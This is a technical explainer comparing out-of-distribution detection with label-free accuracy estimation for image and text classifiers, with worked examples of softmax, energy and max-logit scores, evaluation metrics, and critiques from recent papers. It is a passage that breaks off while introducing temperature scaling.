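# Why detecting out-of-distribution inputs differs from estimating accuracy on out-of-distribution test sets

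## Two questions about unlabelled data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class on a fixed list. It learns from examples that people have labelled. The distribution those examples come from is called the source, and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Classifiers in everyday use often receive such data, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a camera fogs up, or users upload unexpected kinds of pictures. The new data usually arrive without labels because labelling is slow manual work.

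Two lines of research deal with this situation. OOD detection means deciding whether a classifier should handle a single input at all. Accuracy estimation, also known as automated model evaluation, means estimating what share of a classifier's answers on a whole unlabelled collection are right. Researchers often build both from the same network's outputs, which makes them look more alike than they are.

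### From logits to a decision

Take a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs. For each photograph it outputs two raw numbers, one per class. These are the logits, and a larger logit counts in favour of its class. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

In an invented example, a classifier with only two classes, cat and dog, gives a sharp photograph of a cat logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. A blurred photograph of the same cat gets logits of 1.2 and 0.8, and so probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. A photograph of an aeroplane gets logits of 3.5 and 0.5, and so the same probabilities as the sharp cat, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities of the two known classes must sum to one, so the classifier cannot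 assign any probability to "neither".

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a cat-and-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that has a feature useful for separating cats from dogs, because the classifier was not trained to distinguish aeroplanes from either animal. Even random noise can produce high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the probability of its top class averaged 91%.

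A score summarises the outputs for one input as a single number. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the top class. It is 0.95 for the sharp cat, 0.60 for the blurred cat and 0.95 for the aeroplane. Another is the energy score, which is computed from the logits before softmax normalises them. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.9 on the maximum softmax probability, the rule accepts the sharp cat and the aeroplane and flags the blurred cat. Accepting the aeroplane is a mistake. Flagging the blurred cat may also be a mistake, depending on the intended meaning of "out-of-distribution".

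### Changed conditions and new classes

When inputs look different but still belong to the known classes, as with a blurred photograph of a cat, the change is called a covariate shift. Li and colleagues give image noise, typed instead of handwritten characters, and cartoons instead of photographs as examples. Much experimental work uses the term loosely, for any change that leaves the true labels alone. Strictly, it means that the distribution of inputs changes, $P_T(x) \neq P_S(x)$, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same, $P_T(y \mid x) = P_S(y \mid x)$, where S is the source and T is the target, the distribution the model now faces. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) adds the support condition that every input possible under the target was already possible under the source. Blur fits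 this strict definition badly, because a heavily blurred photograph may resemble nothing in the training set, and the blur may remove the detail that distinguished a cat from a dog.

The aeroplane is a case of semantic shift. Its class was absent from training, so the model has "no hope of reaching a correct label", as Li and colleagues put it. The formal definitions in the literature are somewhat muddled. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) both define semantic shift as a change in $P(Y)$. Taken literally, that would also cover a test set with more dogs and fewer cats. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays fixed. That cannot describe aeroplanes,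 because pictures of aeroplanes change the inputs too. In the experiments of all three papers, though, semantic shift means classes that were missing from training.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used "out-of-distribution" for both kinds of shift from the start. They tested a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative on product reviews, which changed the conditions but kept the same classes. They also trained a text classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and tested it on five others, which introduced new classes.

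According to Yang and colleagues, detection research has since settled mostly, but not entirely, on detecting new classes. They allow that a medical classifier may be right to refuse any image that departs from its training conditions. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that ordinary classifiers, by contrast, should cope with changed conditions and still flag new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some covariate shifts make the classification task ill-posed, so that it is best to discard the prediction, but concedes that there is no universal definition of where that boundary lies. This seems right. For example, a classifier should label a slightly blurred photo of a cat but refuse one so blurred that only a grey smear is visible.

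The dispute matters in practice because existing scores do not distinguish the two shifts. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examined seven detectors for the ImageNet image collection and found that none could reject a large share of new-class images without also rejecting a large share of the covariate-shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

### The two tasks as functions

Write $f$ for the trained classifier, $s$ for a score and $\tau$ for a threshold. A detector is a function of one input:

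$$g(x; \tau, f) = \begin{cases} \text{accept} & \text{if } s(x; f) > \tau \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s(x; f) \le \tau \end{cases}$$

An accuracy estimator is a function of the classifier and a whole set of $N$ unlabelled inputs:

$$A\big(f, \{x_1, \dots, x_N\}\big) = \hat{a} \in [0, 1]$$

The first form follows *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, in which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) set the threshold so that a high fraction of in-distribution inputs pass. Their basic detector needs no out-of-distribution examples for this, which is useful because no collection of them could be complete. It classifies each photograph independently of the other test photographs.

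People want such a verdict when an individual input requires action. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, mention calling in a human, steering towards a safe state, or making no prediction. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver when it meets an object unlike any in its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats OOD monitoring as one safeguard for aircraft that use cameras to land.

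The second form comes from Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*. The quantity that $\hat{a}$ should match is the true accuracy,

$$a = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted class, $y_i$ the true one, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Deng and Zheng describe the step up in level neatly: in ordinary classification a sample is an image and its label is a class, whereas here a sample is an entire dataset and its label is the classifier's accuracy on it. Garg and colleagues assume three ingredients: the model, labelled source data that it has not trained on, and unlabelled target data. Some estimators do guess, input by input, whether the classifier was right, and then count. Others go straight to the total. Either way the product is one number for the set, and errors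 on individual inputs can cancel out.

That number is useful to whoever is responsible for the whole system. Deng and Zheng give the example of number-plate recognition, where even labelling every car would not cover every kind of light and weather. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) covers monitoring a deployed model without current labels, and *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) does the same for the error rate of radar systems. A related use is ranking several candidate models on one unlabelled set to pick the best for a new setting (Deng, Tu and colleagues, *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, 2025).

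Accuracy estimators usually rely on the closed-set assumption that every test input belongs to one of the training classes. Deng and Zheng require it, and Deng, Tu and colleagues enforce it. Two of their test collections share only some of ImageNet's classes, so they discard the logits for the other ImageNet classes before they compute anything.

Suppose the classifier labels 780 of 1,000 blurred images of cats and dogs correctly. Its accuracy of 0.78 is worth knowing because it may determine whether the system stays in service. A detector that flagged the whole set would discard 780 correct predictions. If the set instead contains 1,000 images of aeroplanes, the predicted class is always cat or dog and the true class never is, so every term in the sum is zero and the accuracy is zero by definition. There is nothing to estimate, and the detector should flag all 1,000. An estimator that used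 average confidence as its estimate of accuracy would report 95% if every aeroplane produced the logits of the earlier example.

The two tasks come closest in energy-based methods, which researchers have used for both. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, compute a single statistic from the energies of a whole test set and predict accuracy from it. They distinguish this from Liu and colleagues' use of energy to detect individual unfamiliar inputs: "our work is towards predicting the model's accuracy on unlabeled OOD test sets". Here "OOD" refers only to changed conditions, because Peng and colleagues also adopt the closed-set assumption.

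### What counts as success

Researchers test a detector on a mix of inputs they already know to be familiar or unfamiliar. With familiar inputs as the positives, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores above a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. If three familiar cats score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 and two unfamiliar aeroplanes score 0.92 and 0.50, the cat scores higher in four of the six cat-aeroplane pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

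Only the order of the scores matters for detection, so a score can be useless as a probability and still detect well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on noise, but its scores still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to score higher still. In their text experiments, the maximum softmax probability separated product reviews from film reviews with an AUROC of 0.95, but its AUROC on the unseen newsgroups was only 0.75. The score was therefore better at flagging reviews that might have been labelled correctly than posts on subjects that could not have been, though the comparison is loose because the classifiers and texts were different.

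AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. FPR95 measures the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports that ODIN, an early detector, reduced this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Neither measure reflects how common unfamiliar inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 photographs show aeroplanes and the rest show cats and dogs, a detector with an FPR95 of 10% flags 90 aeroplanes and 495 cats and dogs, so about 85% of its alarms are false. Both measures also rely on the "unfamiliar" test images really being unfamiliar. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of several popular test collections for ImageNet detectors, and 59.5% of those from one collection, Places, contained an object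 from a known class. A detector that correctly accepted those images would have scored worse for it.

An accuracy estimator is graded on each test set as a whole. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. One of Deng and Zheng's estimators estimated a digit classifier's accuracy at 26.28% on photographs of house numbers, where the true accuracy was 25.46%, and at 50.14% on digits from another handwritten collection, where it was 64.08%. The gaps are 0.82 and 13.94 points, so the MAE is 7.38. Two test sets are very few, and the average doesn't show that one estimate was excellent and the other poor.

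Many papers report correlation instead. They compute a statistic on many test sets and check how closely it tracks accuracy. The coefficient of determination, R², is the fraction of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures only how well the statistic ranks the test sets by accuracy. Deng, Tu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments used 95 test sets, made by applying 19 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. On those sets, the average top-class probability had an R² of 0.970 for one network and 0.543 for another, so a good result for one classifier may not hold for another.

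A high correlation is also a weaker result than a low error. A statistic that is exactly ten points above the true accuracy on every test set has a perfect R² and a perfect ρ, but its MAE is 10 points when it is used directly as an estimate of accuracy. Correcting the offset requires test sets with known accuracy, and the correction must also hold on the new data.

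## How a detector scores a single input

The detectors that need the fewest resources use only the logits of an existing classifier. They require no retraining or out-of-distribution data, and they leave the classifier's predictions unchanged. Most work on these detectors uses the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit or the energy score.

### Three summaries of the same logits

The maximum softmax probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline, relies on a classifier favouring one class for a familiar input and spreading the probability over several for an unfamiliar one. The aeroplane in the earlier example, which got 0.95 for cat, breaks this pattern, and familiar inputs can break it too. Suppose a classifier knows ten breeds of terrier, and a clear photograph of one terrier raises the logits of all ten to about 8, with every other logit negligible. Softmax divides the probability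 among the ten breeds, so the top one gets about 0.1 and the photograph looks unfamiliar.

The maximum logit is the largest raw output, before softmax. For the terrier it is 8, no matter how many other breeds have logits close to that. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) traces the score to a 2019 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, who had this kind of case in mind. The score improved AUROC by more than 10% in some tests with many classes, but made little difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

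The energy score uses every logit. It comes from the denominator of the softmax formula, which is easiest to see for the top class:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The denominator adds up the evidence for all the classes, and dividing by it removes any trace of how large that total was. Energy is minus the log of the total:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Large logits therefore mean low energy, and a detector treats low energy as a sign of familiarity. Taking the log of the top probability connects the three scores:

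$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} = z_{\max} + E(x)$$

The log of the maximum softmax probability is the maximum logit plus the energy. Liu and colleagues, who proposed energy as a detection score, base their argument against softmax on this identity. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit, which raises the sum, and a lower energy, which reduces it.

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit shows the loss most plainly. The maximum logit rises by $c$, the energy falls by $c$, and the probability does not move. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) gives short proofs of both facts. The sharp cat and the aeroplane from the earlier example are such a pair, since their logits differ by exactly 0.5 in each class:

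| Photograph | Logits (cat, dog) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat | 4.0, 1.0 | 0.95 | 4.0 | −4.05 |
| Aeroplane | 3.5, 0.5 | 0.95 | 3.5 | −3.55 |
| Blurred cat | 1.2, 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.2 | −1.71 |

Energy separates the sharp cat from the aeroplane, which softmax could not do. But the blurred cat has a higher energy than the aeroplane, so any threshold that flags the aeroplane also flags the blurred cat. The numbers are invented, but real classifiers produce the same ordering often enough to cause problems.

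Negative energy is $-E = z_{\max} + r$, where $z_{\max}$ is the maximum logit and $r = \log \sum_j e^{z_j - z_{\max}}$. The term $r$ is near 0 when one class dominates and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes tie. The log of the maximum softmax probability is $\log p_{\max} = -r$. Other logits close to the maximum therefore make an input look more familiar by energy and less familiar by softmax, but don't affect the maximum logit score. For the terrier, $r$ is $\log 10$, or 2.3, so its energy is −10.3. Since $r$ can't exceed 0.7 with two classes but can reach 6.9 with a thousand, the choice of score matters more for classifiers with many classes.

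Whether high logits for the other classes should raise or lower an input's familiarity score seems to depend on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared the scores on three image networks. The maximum softmax probability had the lowest FPR95 on a ResNet-50d, energy had the lowest on a MobileNetV3, and the top logit alone suited a Swin Transformer.

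### Why familiar inputs should have low energy

Liu and colleagues also connect energy to probability density, meaning how common inputs of a given kind are in the training distribution. In an energy-based model, each pair of an input and a label has an energy $E(x, y)$, and the joint density is proportional to $e^{-E(x,y)}$. If one sets $E(x, y) = -z_y$ and sums over the labels, the result is

$$-\log p(x) = E(x) + \log Z,$$

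where $Z$ is a normalising constant. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, spell out the consequence: $Z$ is the same for every input, so it cannot affect the ranking, and energy can stand in for $-\log p(x)$.

Ordinary training never fits this density. The usual loss for a labelled example is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. This loss depends on the logits only through softmax, so adding 5 to all the logits of one image and subtracting 3 from all the logits of another would not change the loss or the predictions, but it would change the energies by −5 and +3. Two classifiers with identical probabilities on every input can therefore rank those inputs by energy in completely different orders. Liu and colleagues claim more than the derivation supports when they call energy scores "provably aligned"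 with the density.

Training does produce a tendency in the right direction. A gradient step on one example raises the correct logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. If the logits could move independently, the energy would change in proportion to

$$-p_y(1 - p_y) + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j^2 .$$

This is negative whenever the correct class has the highest probability. If the classifier gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the value is −0.24 + 0.16 = −0.08. Training therefore tends to lower the energy of images that the classifier gets right. No term in the loss raises the energy of aeroplane images, and their energy depends on whatever features they share with cats and dogs.

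### Setting the threshold

An engineer sets the threshold using only familiar data, and the data needs no labels. Suppose the engineer runs the classifier on 1,000 source images that it was not trained on, sorts them from lowest to highest energy, and finds that the 950th has an energy of −3.2. The detector then accepts any input with an energy of −3.2 or lower and flags the rest. In the notation of the previous section, the score is $s = -E$, and $\tau$ lies just below 3.2.

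This procedure fixes only the false alarm rate, at about 5% of new source images. The share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses could be 3% or 90%, and it can't be estimated from the source data. The 5% rate also holds only while familiar inputs come from the source distribution. If fog lowers the logits for cats and dogs, their energies rise and false alarms become more common, although no new class has appeared.

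The formula also allows a temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the sum and multiplies the result. Liu and colleagues raised $T$ from 1 to 1,000 and found that larger values made familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart. They therefore recommend $T = 1$, which leaves only the threshold to tune.

### The original results for energy

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset. The network gives them maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which barely distinguish them, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. By the identity above, their maximum logits must be about 11.2 and 7.1. Nearly all the difference that softmax removed is therefore in the maximum logit, which would have separated this pair just as well as the energy.

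They then tested the same network on six collections of unfamiliar images. Replacing softmax confidence with energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, so the detector wrongly accepted about a third of the unfamiliar images instead of about half. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90 to 91.88, out of a perfect 100. On two of the collections, AUROC fell even though FPR95 improved. It dropped from 91.89 to 90.96 on SVHN and from 88.50 to 85.22 on Textures, a set of close-up photographs of surfaces.

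On those two collections, the energy score did better at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images but must have done worse at others. A user willing to tolerate more false alarms to catch more unfamiliar images might have been better off with softmax there. The headline reduction of 18 points was measured only at the 95% threshold.

It also comes from one easy dataset. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60%, so the detector still let through nearly three-quarters of the unfamiliar images. A detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance between an input's internal features and those of each known class reached 54.04% on the same network.

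### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

A detector can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs better if the network can be changed and some unfamiliar images are available for training. Outlier exposure continues training on the labelled source data and adds a penalty for confident predictions on a separate, unlabelled set of outliers. The penalty is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, which is 0.5 each for cat and dog. At test time, the detector still uses the maximum softmax probability.

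Liu and colleagues' alternative, energy-bounded fine-tuning, adjusts the energies directly. It adds this penalty to the usual loss:

$$\lambda \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big] \Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the two averages run over familiar images and outliers. For CIFAR-10 the best margins were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. Before weighting, a familiar image incurs a penalty of 9 if its energy is −20 and none if it is −25, while an outlier incurs a penalty of 4 at −7 and none at −4. This closes the gap in the density argument, at least for practical purposes, because the loss now depends on the overall level of the logits, and the margins specify what that level should be for both kinds of image.

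Energy fine-tuning with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning reached 47.55% and outlier exposure 58.10%. The classifier's error on familiar test images hardly changed, going from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100.

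A smaller test on agricultural images suggests that training on outliers matters far more than the choice of scoring formula. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a network to sort photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases, then showed it cars, textures and flowers. Softmax confidence gave an AUROC of 0.482 for cars and 0.415 for flowers, both below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The network was, on the whole, more confident about flowers than about the leaves it had trained on. Switching to the energy score without retraining brought no real improvement, at 0.516 and 0.404. Fine-tuning the energies with 1,600 assorted outlier images raised the scores to 0.938 and 0.952, while outlier exposure with the same images reached 0.873 and 0.826. Energy fine-tuning lowered the classifier's accuracy slightly, from 0.934 to 0.923.

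None of the cars, textures or flowers were in the outlier set, so the benefit carried over to new outliers, though how far it does so in general is less certain. Wu and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on how closely the training outliers resemble later ones. They add that good outliers are scarce in medical and industrial imaging, and that outlier collections often contain some of the known classes, which someone has to filter out.

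### How the scores compare on newer classifiers

Energy's early 18-point improvement on CIFAR-10 has not carried over to every benchmark. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, treating ImageNet's thousand classes as familiar. Averaged over five unfamiliar collections, energy did slightly worse than the maximum softmax probability, with an FPR95 of 50.46% against 49.06% and an AUROC of 84.03 against 84.62. The gap is too small to show which score is better.

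*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet by different recipes, using eight out-of-distribution datasets. No detector was best throughout. SCALE, which rescales the network's internal features before the final score, had the best average rank, at 5.15 out of 21, while the maximum softmax probability ranked low. Detectors like SCALE usually compute an energy score as their last step, so the energy score is still useful as a component even where it is not the best detector on its own.

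The pairing of detector and classifier explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, more than either did alone. Only the type of unfamiliar data explained more, at 34%. Several leading detectors did best, or nearly best, on the standard ResNet-50, which their inventors probably used to develop them. A published ranking is therefore a poor guide for anyone whose classifier was trained differently.

In these experiments, detection improved with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly, so choosing a more accurate classifier does not guarantee better detection. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to modern training methods, such as blending pairs of images, which narrow the range of the maximum logits so that familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

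Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also varied the network design. On a convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit were among the best scores when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data. For more distant images, scores that use the geometry of the internal features did best. They also tested a vision transformer, a newer design, which they had fine-tuned from a large pre-trained model. The best scores there were one built from gradients and one built from the error in reconstructing the features.

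The benchmarks in *CORE* (2026) partly support the simple scores. Logit-based detectors were the most consistent family across network designs, while distance-based ones sometimes failed on particular networks. This doesn't contradict the low rank of softmax confidence in Krumpl and colleagues' study, because a score can be consistently mediocre.

Part of the remaining weakness may be fixable. *TriScore* (2026) points out that training leaves some classes with higher average logits regardless of the image, so raw energy reflects this class bias as well as evidence about the input. To correct for the bias, it subtracts the average logits, measured on in-distribution data, before computing the energy.

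### Doubt about the label and novelty of the input

Li and colleagues argue that no such repair is sufficient, because logits don't measure whether an input is new. A classifier learns which of the known labels fits best. Its logits can indicate uncertainty about that choice, which detectors use as evidence that the input is new. These scores work because uncertainty and novelty often occur together. But a familiar input can be ambiguous, and a new one can resemble a known class so strongly that the classifier is confident.

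Many ImageNet photographs are ambiguous because they show objects from several classes, while the official label names only one. They still come from the distribution the classifiers were trained on. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and tested whether logit-based scores could separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from new classes. The AUROC was only about 0.6.

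The "Striped" category in Textures is the clearest example of confident mistakes on new inputs. Classifiers gave striped surfaces about the same range of confidence as ImageNet photographs, and every logit-based score performed at about chance. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread). Random flagging would give 95%, so the scores are better than chance on average, but detectors that use them still accept most of the unfamiliar images.

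One of their examples, from language, is weaker than it looks. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the model's training data, so a detector of new classes should accept these examples, and the model may have answered many of them correctly.

The network's structure explains how confident mistakes arise. The last layer multiplies a list of internal features $z$ by a matrix $W$ to produce logits. If the features of two inputs differ by some $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(z + v) = Wz$, so the logits are identical, and so is every score computed from them. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) extends this to cases where $Wv$ is small but not zero. Energy changes by at most the length of $Wv$, so it barely changes in these cases. A cat-and-dog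 classifier may have features that register wings, but its training doesn't require the last layer to use them.

Looking at the features directly does not always help. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because training had never required the network to distinguish the two animals. The Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 0.537.

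Independent experiments support the claim that detectors confuse misclassified images with unfamiliar ones, but only for some detectors. Krumpl and colleagues split the familiar images into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong. The maximum softmax probability separated the correctly labelled images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 90.72, but the figure fell to 67.70 for the mislabelled images. GRAM, a detector built from statistics of the features at many layers, scored 89.67 for the correctly labelled images and 89.66 for the mislabelled ones. Its scores hardly depend on whether the classifier is right, so a detector can avoid this confusion.

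Poor training labels seem to make it harder to distinguish errors on known classes from unknown inputs. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained on partly wrong labels and found that their low-confidence errors on known classes fell in the same energy range as unknown inputs. These low-confidence errors made up 93.2% of all errors on known classes.

Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies, and their most troubling finding is that outlier exposure can make a classifier less accurate in changed conditions. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. The network with outlier exposure was better at detecting most collections of new classes, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy on familiar classes in changed conditions, such as corrupted images, was more than 10% lower. Training a network to have low confidence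 on a wide range of unusual images apparently also lowers its confidence on unusual images of familiar classes. Liu and colleagues report nearly unchanged error after energy fine-tuning, but they measured it on the original test set. Li and colleagues did not test energy fine-tuning, so how much accuracy it loses in changed conditions remains unknown.

Another remedy is to measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, for example by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. But this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs it would vanish, so it could not reveal that a picture of an aeroplane was out of distribution. In a small experiment with three classes, detection did get worse as the training set grew.

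Adding an explicit class for "anything else" trains a network on the right question, whether an input falls outside the known classes, but that class needs representative examples. Li and colleagues taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of everything else. The network then flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

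### Why a density does not answer the question either

One could drop the classifier and train a generative model, which learns the density $p(x)$ of the familiar data, then flag whatever has a low density. Li and colleagues object that this is still the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is out-of-distribution are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})},$$

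where ID stands for in-distribution. A model of the familiar data supplies only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$. An input may be rare among familiar data and rarer still among unfamiliar data, in which case it is probably familiar.

In their one-dimensional example, familiar points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar points follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect density model of the familiar points flags anything far from 0 in either direction. But a point at −2 is almost certainly familiar, because the unfamiliar points lie on the other side. The perfect model therefore has an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, detects unfamiliar points better because it flags only points far to the right. Its AUROC approaches 0.92, the highest any score can reach here.

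Density also depends on how we represent the data. Expressing brightness on a logarithmic scale changes the density of every image and can change which images look rare, but it doesn't change the ratio in Bayes' rule. A related problem is that density can reflect fine distinctions that are irrelevant to the detection task. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures how common each breed is may rate a typical dog 100 times less likely than a typical cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect aeroplanes.

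A detector can instead test whether an input is typical, meaning that it lies where most of the probability is, but someone still has to choose which property to judge typicality by. In many dimensions, the region with most of the probability can be far from where the density peaks. In a high-dimensional normal distribution, for example, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie at some distance from it. The centre is therefore highly atypical when judged by that distance, but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its coordinates.

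Experiments on images show the same conflict. When Li and colleagues fitted a density model to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 and then deliberately made the fit worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily. A diffusion transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet, did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately without having trained on any. Energy is at best a stand-in for $-\log p(x)$, so this objection would still apply even if energy were proven to match the density.

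### Replies to the objection

Li and colleagues acknowledge that broad pre-training helps. A network that has seen many kinds of images learns features that a narrow classification task doesn't require. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the maximum logit was 80.4% for a standard ResNet-50 and 44.8% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a large transformer pre-trained on images from across the internet. But when Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that transformer's features, using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, its AUROC was still more than five points below perfect. Ordinary detectors don't have access to such examples. Some other gains from pre-training are partly illusory, because several of the best networks had pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD's images come from, and had therefore already seen the supposedly new classes.

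The class for "anything else" also works better in a narrow field than the hamster example suggests. Shah trained one for the apple leaves with the same 1,600 outliers, and it detected cars, textures and flowers with an AUROC of at least 0.999, although training included no images from those collections. A modest sample of other images may be enough when every familiar input is a photograph of an apple leaf. It is not enough for an autonomous car, because the car's familiar inputs are varied and, as Li and colleagues note, its unfamiliar ones are different each time.

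A more radical reply changes the goal from finding new inputs to finding inputs the model cannot handle. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a 2022 proposal by Jaeger and colleagues to evaluate new-class detection, error detection and related tasks together as failure detection. Under this goal, doubt about the label is a good reason to flag a photograph, because the classifier may well be wrong, and the AUROC of 0.6 on ambiguous ImageNet images looks much less damaging. This goal is probably more useful for many practical purposes, but it does not help with the striped textures, because the classifier is confident, every answer it could give is wrong, and the logits provide no warning.

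## How accuracy is estimated for a whole unlabelled test set

Most accuracy estimators begin with each input's maximum softmax probability, or confidence. All the estimators below rely on the closed-set assumption.

### Average confidence and temperature scaling

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence over the $N$ inputs:

$$\hat{a}_{\text{AC}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k \, p_k(x_i)$$

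One estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence on the test images, which requires only the classifier and the unlabelled images. The estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on those images, meaning that it correctly labels 80% of the images it gives a confidence of 0.8, 60% of those it gives 0.6, and so on. Modern neural networks are rarely calibrated. They tend to be overconfident, so their average confidence overstates their accuracy. On FMoW, a collection of satellite images from different years and regions, Garg and colleagues found that average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 33.53 percentage points.

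Temperature scaling is the usual remedy. It divides every logit by a positive number $T$ before softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

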